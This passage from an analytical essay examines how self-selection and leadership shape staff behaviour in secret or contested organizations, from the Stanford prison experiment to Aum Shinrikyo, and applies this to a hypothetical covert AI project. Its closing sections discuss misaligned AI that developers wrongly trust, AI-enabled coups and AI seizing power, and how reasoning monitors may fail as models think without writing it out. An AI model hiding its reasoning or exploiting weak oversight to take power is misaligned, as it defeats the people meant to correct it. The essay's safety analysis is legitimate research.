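| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 2.99 | 2.71 | 0.6 |
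| Authoritarianism | 2.67 | 2.41 | 0.4 |
| Empathy | 3.39 | 3.63 | −0.4 |
| Altruism | 2.45 | 2.57 | −0.4 |

All seven differences were in the predicted direction. Carnahan and McFarland used one-sided tests, which count only differences in that direction. In a two-sided test, the differences in authoritarianism, empathy and altruism would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is much stronger evidence for the difference in aggression.

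The volunteers might have shaped their answers to seem suited to a prison study. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked two groups of other students to answer as if they were applying, one group for each study. The two groups' scores did not differ on any trait, so pretense probably does not explain the gaps between the actual volunteers.

Most of the selection seems to have come from people choosing not to apply. The general advertisement drew 61 usable applications within two weeks. The prison advertisement, at universities with similar total enrollment, drew only 18 over a longer period, and Carnahan and McFarland had to run it on two more campuses to reach 30. The three extra words in the prison advertisement apparently deterred more than two-thirds of the people who would otherwise have volunteered.

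The people who volunteered for the prison study were still fairly ordinary. Their averages on most traits were near the middle of the scale, and a statistical model using all seven traits correctly classified only 16 of the 30 as prison-study volunteers. As in the laboratory labor markets for immoral work, self-selection changed the mix of people without excluding ordinary ones.

Carnahan and McFarland did not run a mock prison, so they could not tell whether their volunteers would have behaved worse than other students. They suggest that small differences could grow, because groups tend to strengthen whatever inclinations their members share. *Can good people really turn bad?* (Jarrett, 2007) quotes their proposal that like-minded people weaken each other's restraints against abuse. If so, selection would make the later change larger, and a study that attributed all the cruelty to selection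 alone or to change alone would be wrong.

### The reply from Haney and Zimbardo

Zimbardo and Craig Haney, who had helped run the Stanford experiment, replied in 2009, and *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment* (McGreal, 2013) summarizes their case. The participants had scored within the normal range on personality tests, the guards' scores had not differed from the prisoners', and the scores had not predicted how individuals behaved in either role. Haney and Zimbardo thought this ruled out any explanation based on traits.

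It was not enough, because the sample was tiny. There were only 11 guards, and they fell into three rough types (cruel, strict but fair, and friendly). McGreal calculates that even an analysis of all 21 people in the study's design would have had less than a 9% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of personality. The original 1973 report had been more careful and said that personality might have had an important effect.

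The participants may not have been typical either. They averaged 4.57 for authoritarianism, compared with 3.78 among the 2,099 people on whom researchers had developed the scale. Haney and Zimbardo considered the difference small. Carnahan and McFarland replied that they had never denied the power of the situation and were making a point about who chooses to enter it. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with the two advertisements, so the case for self-selection at Stanford rests on one modest study done 33 years later.

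### What the guards were told

Recordings and documents from the experiment's archive have also weakened Haney and Zimbardo's view that the guards' aggression was a natural result of wearing the uniform and having power. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) uses this material, much of it uncovered by the researcher Thibault Le Texier, to show that the experimenters had urged the guards to be harsh.

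The student who played the warden briefed the guards for five or six hours before the prisoners arrived. He told them to order prisoners around, and when one guard worried about where "sadisms" might lead, he replied that a health center was nearby. Eleven of the prison's 17 rules, which the guards had supposedly written, were copied from one of the warden's earlier projects. One recruit left after the briefing, before the first shift, because he objected to how the guards would treat the prisoners. His departure removed someone who might have restrained the others.

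There is also a complete recording of the warden trying to persuade a mild guard to toughen up. He said "we", "us" or "our" 57 times, told the guard that the experiment depended on him, and argued that its results would help to reform prisons. Haslam and colleagues conclude that leaders get people to be cruel by convincing them that they belong to a team whose noble cause requires cruelty. In Bandura's terms, the warden was offering a moral justification. However, the recording covers only one meeting, with a guard who was not persuaded, and less than a tenth of the experiment was recorded.

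Zimbardo replied that his team had asked the guards to be firm but not brutal, and had forbidden them to hit anyone. By his account, nobody was domineering during the first two shifts, and the abuse began only after the prisoners rebelled on the second day. He added that some guards stayed kind throughout, so the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative. This variation is a reasonable defense against the charge that all the guards were following instructions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the situation overpowered individual character. He also noted that none of the kind guards stepped in to stop the others.

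Two later prison studies suggest that how guards are led affects their behavior more than the role of guard itself. In 1979, the Australian researchers Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams compared mock prisons run in different ways, and only the authoritarian one produced hostility like that in the Stanford experiment. They attributed the hostility mainly to how a prison is run, not to the personalities of the people in it. In a British study that Haslam and Reicher ran for the BBC, nobody told the guards to be tough, and they were not cruel. Zimbardo objected that people behave differently when they know they will be on television. The two sides later partly reconciled, and in a joint statement Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) called both the Stanford and BBC experiments valid.

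Together, the prison studies support the view that leaders can influence the volunteers they already have. They are poor evidence that a role transforms people on its own, and they do not establish how much worse the Stanford volunteers already were than other students.

The same argument arose over Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees in 2003. Zimbardo testified for one of the guards, Ivan Frederick, saying he had a fine record and the abuse was completely out of character. But Carnahan and McFarland point out that Frederick and Charles Graner, whom they describe as the ringleaders, had asked to work in the part of the prison where the abuse happened because they had been prison guards at home. Their commander, who had no such experience, agreed. The commander later testified that other guards in the unit knew there was a line they should not cross. Bad conditions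 in the prison and a bad way of choosing guards could both have contributed to the abuse.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

One test outside prisons and wars comes from banking. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them about $20. Beforehand, a random half answered questions about their jobs, and the rest answered questions about topics such as how much television they watched.

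The bankers who had been thinking about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is close to honest. Those who had been thinking about work reported 58.2%. Since an honest person wins half the time on average, the share of losing tosses that people misreported is

2 × (share of tosses reported as wins − 0.5)

This gives about 3% for the first group and 16% for the second. Employees in other industries did not become less honest when they thought about their jobs.

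The bankers were randomly assigned the questions they answered, so the difference between the groups cannot be due to who goes into banking. The result suggests that these bankers had learned to associate their work with looser standards, which they did not apply at other times. A personality test taken at home might therefore fail to predict how someone behaves in the office. But the experiment could not show that people in general would have learned those standards, because people who become bankers may be unusually quick to adopt them.

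The effect may not be general. In 2019, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect of thinking about work. Cultures differ between banks, so the two results could both be right. Cohn and his coauthors replied that selective participation could also explain the new result, because many banks had declined to take part and those with the worst cultures had the most reason to refuse. Any study of contested organizations has this problem, and with secret ones, researchers may not know which organizations are missing from their sample.

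There is also evidence of selection into finance. Gill, Heinz and colleagues measured how trustworthy business and economics students were in a laboratory game and later checked what jobs they took. Students who wanted to work in finance were less trustworthy than the others, and so were those who went on to work in it. The students played the game before their careers began, so working in finance could not have made them less trustworthy.

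### How to separate selection from change

A study has to measure people who join and similar people who do not, both before and after. The gap between the two groups at the end is then the sum of two parts:

selection = joiners' score before − others' score before

change = (joiners' score after − joiners' score before) − (others' score after − others' score before)

Suppose that future recruits to a security service average 3.0 on a seven-point scale of moral disengagement, while similar people who take other jobs average 2.6. Three years later, the averages are 3.7 and 2.7. Selection accounts for 0.4 of the final 1.0-point gap, and change accounts for the other 0.6. The researcher also has to keep measuring people who quit, because their departure could otherwise shift the average and be mistaken for change.

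Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues used a design like this in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), a study of young German men. Those who later entered the military were already less agreeable in high school than those who did not. Recruits then changed in the same direction as this selection. After training, they were less agreeable than a comparison group, and the difference was still there five years later.

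Even this design has a weakness, because the men who chose the military might have become less agreeable anyway. A lottery solves this problem. Argentina used one to decide which young men had to do military service, and Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky found in *Conscription and Crime* (2011) that the drafted men were more likely to have a criminal record later. Selection cannot explain this difference, but the men may have turned to crime because service delayed the start of their working lives, rather than because the army changed their morals.

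To settle the Stanford dispute, researchers would need to vary both the people and the leadership. They could recruit one group with each of Carnahan and McFarland's advertisements, then give half of each group a harsh briefing and the other half a neutral one. If only the harsh briefing mattered, self-selection would be unimportant. If the harsh briefing produced much more cruelty among people who had answered the prison advertisement than among the others, selection and leadership would be reinforcing each other. The researchers would need many separate prisons, because guards influence one another and a single prison shows only one possible outcome. Zimbardo says ethical objections now rule out fully repeating his experiment.

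### Why the difference matters for prevention

If cruel or careless staff were mostly that way when they arrived, better screening would prevent much of the harm. The evidence on volunteers suggests that looking harder at anyone eager for a post most people avoid would be an inexpensive precaution. At Abu Ghraib, that would have meant checking two guards' records before granting their request.

Screening could not have prevented the massacre at Józefów. If at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot carried on, even a perfect test would have meant rejecting at least four out of five. When ordinary people will do the harm, preventing it requires changing the orders, the routine or how hard it is to refuse. Trapp told the whole battalion that men could be excused from the shooting, so anyone who accepted had to do so in front of his comrades. More men might have accepted if they could have done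 so in private.

Bandura's mechanisms suggest other measures. Requiring documents to describe harmful acts in plain words makes euphemism harder. Requiring a named person to approve each step makes it harder to spread responsibility, and telling staff what their work led to makes the consequences harder to ignore. Secret organizations, however, have security reasons to do the opposite of all three.

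Outsiders can also notice what insiders have come to accept. By the fifth night at Stanford, Zimbardo, who was playing the prison's superintendent, had by his own account stopped noticing the prisoners' suffering. Christina Maslach, a psychologist he was dating, came to take him to dinner, saw guards tormenting hooded and chained prisoners, and ran out in tears. They argued furiously, and he ended the experiment the next morning. He stopped because Maslach, who had spent no time in the prison, was free to walk in and object. No personality test would have kept him out, since he was in charge and had not applied to be a guard.

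## How the make-up of a staff affects safety

Safety depends on people working carefully, reporting faults and, most drastically, getting dangerous work stopped, as Maslach did. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another, so self-selection could make a staff safer in one way and more dangerous in another.

*Working with care* means following procedures, checking the results and noticing when something looks wrong. It should depend mostly on conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly and reliable. People who are very willing to take risks should be less careful.

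*Reporting faults* means telling someone who can fix them, even when the fault is one's own. Moral disengagement probably discourages reporting, because an employee who has decided that a leak did no real harm sees little reason to mention it. Careerists also have a motive to keep quiet.

*Stopping work* means refusing to continue, or making others stop, until the danger is gone. Moral aversion should make people more likely to do this, while ideological commitment should make them less likely to if they think the cause cannot wait. A large risk appetite could also help, because stopping work takes courage.

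Small weaknesses in noticing dangers, reporting them and stopping work add up. Suppose that someone notices a danger 90% of the time, that whoever notices it reports it 90% of the time, and that a report stops the work 90% of the time. Work then stops for 73% of dangers. If each figure falls to 80%, work stops for only 51%.

Several people may notice the same danger, and only one of them has to report it. If five people notice and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the staff are less forthcoming and each has a 20% chance, it is 67%. If secrecy divides up the work so that only one person can notice the danger, the chance is 30% even with the more forthcoming staff. In this example, dividing up the work lowers the chance of a report much more than having a less forthcoming staff does.

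### Personality and unsafe behavior

Most of the evidence on traits and safety comes from ordinary workplaces. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) combined earlier studies and found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely. Openness to experience made no difference. Agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation, explained more of the variation in safety behavior than any other broad trait. The narrower traits of sensation seeking, altruism, anger and impulsiveness were also linked to how safely people behaved.

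Some of these traits also affect who joins. The students who answered Carnahan and McFarland's prison advertisement were more aggressive than other volunteers and probably less altruistic. Young Germans who entered the military were less agreeable than their classmates before they joined. These findings support the third step of the claim about secret and contested organizations, that the people they attract differ in ways that matter for safety.

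But the link with agreeableness may not hold for all three acts. Someone who likes to get along with colleagues probably won't endanger them by leaving a machine unguarded, but may be slow to tell them to stop what they are doing. Results vary even for routine care. Among 120 construction workers whose supervisors rated their behavior, the more agreeable ones followed safety rules less. *Investigating the Effects of Personality on the Safety Behavior*, a 2022 survey of 344 gold miners in Ghana, agrees with the meta-analysis on one point, that openness had no significant direct link with safe behavior.

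### Accidents that nobody reports

Moral disengagement is closer to the traits that should matter in contested work. The psychologists Petitta, Probst and Barbaranelli (2017) measured it by surveying 1,033 employees of 28 Italian organizations about their excuses for breaking safety rules, and also asked about accidents they had not reported. Employees who made more excuses left more accidents unreported. An employee one standard deviation above average in moral disengagement would be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in underreporting (a standardized coefficient of 0.24). Among the roughly 160 employees who had had an accident to report, the coefficient was 0.22, and moral disengagement explained about 5% of the variation in reporting beyond that explained by job type and sector.

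This allows a rough estimate of how much self-selection might matter. Suppose that a contested organization's staff is half a standard deviation more morally disengaged than an ordinary one, a gap similar to several that Carnahan and McFarland found for other traits. Underreporting would be 0.12 standard deviations higher. If 10% of ordinary employees would conceal a serious accident, about 12% of the contested organization's staff would. With a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, the largest that Carnahan and McFarland found, about 14% would.

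These increases are modest, and they rest on the assumption that moral disengagement causes the silence, not the reverse. The survey also relied on people to disclose what they had hidden from their employers, which the most secretive may not have done.

Moral disengagement also depended on workplace culture. It was lower in organizations with a bureaucratic culture, built around rules, and higher in those with a technocratic one, built around results. Differences in moral disengagement accounted for the whole link between culture and underreporting. A company could also increase moral disengagement through recruitment. *Involving Moral and Ethical Principles in Safety Management Systems*, a 2021 review of how companies break safety rules, lists hiring people "who have a greater propensity to morally disengage" among the ways to quiet workers' unease. An organization that asks its recruiters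 for people who "get things done" might hire such people unintentionally.

### Safety climate compared with personal traits

*Safety climate* is the staff's shared view of how much safety matters where they work. Employees form it by watching what managers reward, punish and ignore. For example, a notice telling workers to wear goggles has little effect if the foreman praises whoever finishes first.

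Beus and colleagues compared personality with safety climate, which is the staff's shared view of safety. Climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety behavior, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism still contributed substantially. Climate is also more strongly associated with accidents than personality is. The part of climate that best predicts injuries is how committed staff think their managers are to safety.

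The comparison probably overstates the effect of climate a little, because the same people often rate both the climate and their own conduct. A careless worker, for example, may say that nobody at his plant cares about safety. The staff also help to create the climate, so some of its effect may be due to who works there. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) uses attraction-selection-attrition theory to explain how. When conscientious people work together, they reinforce each other's good habits and correct each other's unsafe ones.

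But the make-up of the staff does not seem to be the main source of safety climate. A review by He and colleagues combined 136 studies of 38 possible influences. The quality of people's dealings with each other had the strongest association with safety climate, followed by the organization's general atmosphere and its leadership. Most of the studies measured everything at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

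He and colleagues also distinguish the *level* of a safety climate, which is how highly the staff think the organization values safety, from its *strength*, which is how much they agree. A uniform staff could therefore agree very strongly that the organization places little value on safety. If everyone in a secret laboratory believes that the deadline matters more than the checklist, they may skip checks without being ordered to.

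Good leadership can also make traits matter less. In the group of construction workers, those whose supervisors emphasized safety behaved more safely, and some of the links between personality and behavior were weaker among them. A program with close supervision might therefore get safe work from people who would be careless elsewhere.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet army produced anthrax for weapons at Compound 19, a secret plant in Sverdlovsk. According to UTMB, a medical school in Texas, a maintenance worker there removed an air filter from a vent in early April 1979. Nobody replaced it before production resumed, and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. At least 66 people died.

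Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons program and then moved to the United States, gave a fuller account. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that he said the technician left a note saying the clogged filter needed replacing. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek added that the shift supervisor was in a hurry to get home and did not enter this in the logbook. The next supervisor read the log, saw nothing unusual and started the machines. Hours later, a worker noticed the missing filter, and the supervisor shut production down.

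If Alibek was right (he did not work at the plant at the time), the staff performed two of the three acts fairly well. The technician reported the fault, and the night shift stopped work when they found it. The lapse was an ordinary failure to work with care, and nothing about it suggests unusual scruples or an unusual taste for danger. Alibek described Compound 19 as the busiest production plant in its directorate, and it ran around the clock, so haste explains the lapse at least as well as the supervisor's character does.

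The equipment and procedures also let one slip affect the city. If supervisors at a hypothetical plant forget to pass on a dangerous change at one handover in 1,000, and there are three handovers a day, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 67%. Hiring supervisors who are half as likely to forget reduces it to 42%. Keeping the original supervisors and adding a second person who catches 95% of their lapses reduces the chance of an uncaught lapse to about 5%.

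Secrecy did the most damage after the release. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that a few people inside the base knew at the time what had happened. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and local doctors had to treat the victims without knowing the cause. Outsiders argued about the cause for years. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the American biologist Matthew Meselson doubted his own government's claim that a weapons plant was responsible. He later led the research team that traced the outbreak to the plant.

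Someone inside the base could have warned the city, but they would have risked prison for revealing an illegal program, since the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. No record shows whether a more scrupulous staff would have spoken up. An inspector with the right to enter could have asked about the filter before any employee had to risk prison to give a warning.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

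Individual temperament is easier to see in two accidents at Los Alamos. On the evening of August 21, 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian went back to the laboratory to continue an experiment on a plutonium core. Safety rules forbade working alone, but only a security guard was with him. Daghlian dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly, which set off a brief nuclear chain reaction, and he died 25 days later.

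Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin showed colleagues another experiment with the same core. He used the blade of a screwdriver, instead of the usual safety spacers, to keep two parts of the apparatus from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived, though one, Alvin Graves, became seriously ill.

Slotin knew the danger. He had sat with Daghlian in the hospital, and Enrico Fermi reportedly told him that he would be dead within a year if he went on like that. This is fairly good evidence that his appetite for risk contributed to the accident. It also bears on whether people who risk themselves will risk others, because Slotin exposed everyone watching him to radiation.

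Slotin's case is much weaker evidence about the Los Alamos staff as a whole. Fermi also worked there, and he was alarmed by how Slotin worked. Nobody has shown that secrecy or the bomb's purpose drew people like Slotin to the laboratory, although the boldest physicists may have been more willing to do this particular work once they were there. Slotin's colleagues may simply have deferred to him as the expert.

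Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's happened during preparations for a peacetime test in the Pacific, so the race against Germany cannot explain either. The laboratory tightened its rules after the first death, but no outside inspector made sure that its leading expert followed them.

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand. Staff ran them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away, and nobody at Los Alamos died in one again. The distance protected even bold physicists, so the laboratory did not have to find more cautious ones.

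### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It had a recruitment department, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Members handed out leaflets, taught yoga and meditation on university campuses, and met potential followers through the sect's computer shops and noodle restaurants. They also sought out people with particular skills, including soldiers, police officers and employees of technology companies.

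Aum's scientists joined for various reasons. Many recruits were educated people in their twenties and thirties who had dropped out of conventional careers. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. In the Los Angeles Times' *Police Probe Focuses on Sect's In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* (1995), a chemistry professor blamed Japanese graduate schools for producing people "interested in chemical reactions only". But those schools trained many thousands of scientists who never joined a sect, so their training explains little about who joined.

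Aum did not recruit most of its members as poisoners. The subcommittee's staff believed that tens of thousands of them were innocent devotees and that only an inner circle knew the sect's true nature. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, while ordinary followers helped in the weapons plants, often without knowing what the plants were for. Each crime made the next one easier to commit and made it harder for members of the inner circle to leave, because they were now criminals. In 1989, members killed a follower who had become disillusioned over a friend's death and tried to leave.

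The best source on the sect's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints its main findings. Both the chemical and the biological programs had repeated accidents, but the leaders carried on. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but cut the programs off from people with the right skills.

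Each of the three acts failed for a different reason:

- **Working with care.** Aum chose people for its weapons work because it trusted them. The man who led the biological work had trained in a different specialty, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) points out. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned.
- **Reporting faults.** Leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, so he had a poor idea of what was going wrong.
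- **Stopping work.** Asahara's circle persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents. Danzig and colleagues found no sign of resistance to the move from conventional weapons to chemical and biological ones.

The Aum case supports the claim that selection can ruin safety practice, but the damage came mostly from selection for trust and from the murder of people who wanted to leave. Nobody measured the scientists' moral aversion or risk appetite before they joined. The former leaders were also recalling events from many years earlier, and Danzig and colleagues warn that even their account has gaps.

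Other researchers put more weight on how Asahara ran the sect. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere harmed scientific judgment. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame unchecked fantasies, self-imposed ideological limits and a capricious leader. They were explaining why weapons projects failed, but a chemist who is afraid to report that a process does not work will probably also be afraid to report that it is dangerous. Although the sect used a lot of crude homemade equipment, it had assets of about a billion dollars, so poverty was not the problem.

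Aum faced almost no outside inspection. When neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. In 1990, after officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, something no member could have made it do. But in March 1995, according to the subcommittee, members in the armed forces warned Aum of a coming raid, and it responded by attacking the subway.

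### The naval reactor program

The US naval reactor program shows that a secret organization can be very safe. Since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, the navy's reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident known to have harmed its crews or the public. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, though an automatic reactor shutdown may have made it harder to save one of them, the *Thresher*.

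Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program for more than 30 years, insisted on choosing its officers himself. He interviewed every candidate, often rudely, to see how they thought under pressure and whether they would admit a weakness. He asked the young Jimmy Carter whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy. Carter admitted that he had not, and Rickover asked why, but Carter got the job. Later directors have continued the interviews.

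Long training followed these interviews. Recruits spend about six months in the classroom and another six learning to operate a real reactor under supervision. They must then qualify again on their own ship, where drills and examinations continue for as long as they serve. The program also teaches lessons from accidents in other organizations. More than 5,000 of its people had studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* by 2003, when the board investigating the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, compared NASA with the naval program.

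The *Columbia* board was particularly impressed by how the program handled disagreement. Its managers asked for bad news and minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, they had to look for objections themselves. Operators can shut down a reactor when they see a danger, without first getting an admiral's approval. Rickover also stationed his own representatives in shipyards and laboratories. They reported directly to him and could halt work, so a local manager behind schedule could not overrule them. Examiners from outside the ship test each crew regularly.

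It is hard to say how much selection contributed to the navy's safety record, because the navy never ran reactors with unselected crews. The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961, the cooling system failed on the submarine *K-19*, and eight men died within weeks. Soviet crews included many conscripts, but the shipyard had also rushed *K-19* into service without a backup cooling system, so better recruits might not have prevented the accident.

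The American naval reactor program is also a poor comparison for an ethically contested organization. Its reactor designs are secret, but the public knows it exists. Congress funds it and questions its directors, and few of its recruits think running a submarine's engine is wrong. It can therefore choose from many capable applicants, and a sailor who reports a fault is not exposing a crime.

Even so, careful selection did not keep out everyone who would cheat. In 2007, an inspection found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped routine checks of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. In 2014, the navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a training site in South Carolina. The navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

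## What this implies for a covert AI project

No covert AI project of this kind has come to light, so nobody could study who works in one. The best available forecast combines evidence about other organizations with existing arguments about AI. Most of those arguments are about how few people would take part, and the claim that the wrong people would take part needs separate support.

### The arguments about secrecy

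Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, made a detailed case against secrecy in an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, and he expects whoever builds it first to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. During that time, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the newest systems were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that leaders believe is aligned.

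Kokotajlo's argument about numbers and outside scrutiny would apply even if the leaders chose the few dozen people at random from all the world's AI researchers, because any group that small will miss things that thousands of outsiders might catch. Self-selection would make the problem worse if it produced a group less likely than a random one to notice a fault, report it or stop work.

The makeup of a small group matters more when the group has no objective way to settle its disagreements. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations that convinced them it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. Optimists and pessimists can agree on the result of a calculation, but when they have to guess, the group's conclusion depends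 on how many of each it includes.

Kokotajlo comes closer to an argument about staff composition in a footnote listing ways a system can turn out badly. In one, the AI works as its creators intended but reflects their selfishness, lack of scruples or carelessness about risk. It might then gamble with humanity's future in ways that better people would have rejected in its creators' place. He calls this a type of misalignment, although it falls outside the usual definition because the developers intended the AI's goals. Tests that compare the AI's conduct with its developers' wishes would not detect the problem, so a staff willing to take large risks could do harm even if it checked the AI thoroughly. Kokotajlo offers no evidence that developers pass on their traits this way, and they could do so only through decisions such as which rules to train the AI on. Outsiders could criticize those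 rules if the developers published them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and AI systems could replace those people. In an online discussion of the report, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author, argued that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power instead. They would have to trust the AI, because they "can't easily use humans to control the AIs" when most humans oppose the plan.

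Finnveden's argument depends on how many people would help, and people sometimes agree to do work they object to. In the second Swiss experiment, about 79% of the more morally averse participants still asked for immoral work when refusing would not have prevented it. Plotters might therefore find enough helpers if they could ask openly, but anyone they approach could expose them. Fear of exposure could limit the number of human checkers more than a shortage of willing people does.

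### Why people still have to judge the AI

The make-up of the staff would hardly matter if software could reliably detect a misaligned system. Developers can look for misalignment by reading what a model writes, including the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem, and by inspecting the activity inside the model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey worries that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could make up for the loss, but Lindsey's team at Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute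 describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

People therefore still have to decide whether an alarm is real and whether to trust a model that has set off no alarms. Only a few of them may see the evidence. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited time, but in a covert project the same small staff would set the threshold, read the few transcripts that met it and decide what to do about them, and no outsider could ask about the rest.

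### Who would join

Surveys of AI workers suggest that many would consider military work, depending on its purpose. In a survey of American AI professionals published in 2020 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. A survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published in 2021, found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposition to other military uses, especially logistics.

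The field has changed a lot since both surveys were done, and both asked about work for a lawful government. More recent evidence comes mainly from people who object in public, such as the OpenAI executive who resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Defense Department. Such cases do not show how many of the objectors' colleagues would join a secret project if invited. The surveys suggest that this would depend heavily on what the recruiters said the project was for.

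The model of immoral work predicts that people would sort strongly by moral aversion if recruiters told the truth, because good AI researchers have excellent alternatives. In the earlier example of a 26-franc job with an immorality score of 3, raising the value of the best alternative from 15 francs to 18 lowers the cutoff for moral aversion from 2 to 1. The project would have to pay a great deal more, or recruit people who had very weak aversion or believed in its cause. A small project could find enough of these people, since it might need only 30 from a field of many thousands. If AI took over so much research that capable people had trouble finding work, their alternatives would be worth less, and more people with ordinary consciences would accept.

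Believers are probably the larger worry. A scrupulous researcher might join because he thinks that a rival will otherwise build the same system less carefully, or that one particular leader can be trusted with it. But because of selection on error, people who join for such reasons should underestimate the danger on average, and by more when the danger is harder to estimate. The danger of superhuman AI is hard to estimate because there is no record of accidents to go on.

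### Whom the leaders would choose

A covert project would probably begin with people its leaders already know rather than strangers. Kokotajlo expects the work to happen in a few closed-off teams within an existing organization. The leaders could also reveal the project gradually and exclude anyone who objected. Self-selection into the project would then matter less than the leaders' choices and whatever first brought people into the AI industry.

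Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, discussed in 2013 how such leaders would treat people known for their concern about safety. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, the post that began the debate, is named after Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just exposed secret surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), and "unfriendly AI", an older term for AI whose goals would harm people. It proposed that AI researchers publicly pledge to fight unsafe projects, by going outside the organization if necessary. The pledge would help mainly through distrust rather than leaks, because managers who suspected that any of their staff might be another Snowden would add rules, vet candidates more strictly and work more slowly. If many of the best researchers signed, the project would also have fewer people to recruit.

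One commenter replied that the pledge would probably backfire, because the government would prefer to hire researchers who had not signed, and its project would end up with a smaller share of people who cared about safety. The size of this effect depends on how many sign. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers are seriously worried about safety, that half of them sign, and that nobody else does. A project that excludes everyone who signed can choose from 85% of researchers, of whom about 18% (15 of every 85) are worried. The chance that a randomly chosen team of ten has no worried member rises from about 3% if the team is drawn from the whole field to about 14% if it is drawn only from those who did not sign.

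Officials have occasionally suggested this kind of exclusion. Techdirt's *Former NSA Official* (2014) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, thought people who had justified Snowden's leaks should not get government jobs. He was commenting on the Federal Trade Commission's decision to hire a technologist who had advised the *Washington Post* on the leaked documents. The commission hired him anyway, so Baker's opinion is not evidence of a general policy. A project with something to hide would have a much stronger reason to exclude people who justify leaks.

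The post's defenders reasonably answered that excluding the signers would cripple the project if only a handful of people could do the work and most of them had signed. They admitted that this advantage would disappear once less exceptional scientists could build advanced AI. It has probably weakened since, because AI systems can now do much of the work that once required rare experts.

### Who would stay

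People who changed their minds would find it hard to leave, because they would know that the project existed and roughly what it could do, and its leaders would have strong reason to keep them in it. Kokotajlo also expects the leaders of a secret project to involve the White House early. If an employee then reported the project to the president, he argues, the president's first thought would be "Traitor!" An employee who expected that response might stay and keep quiet.

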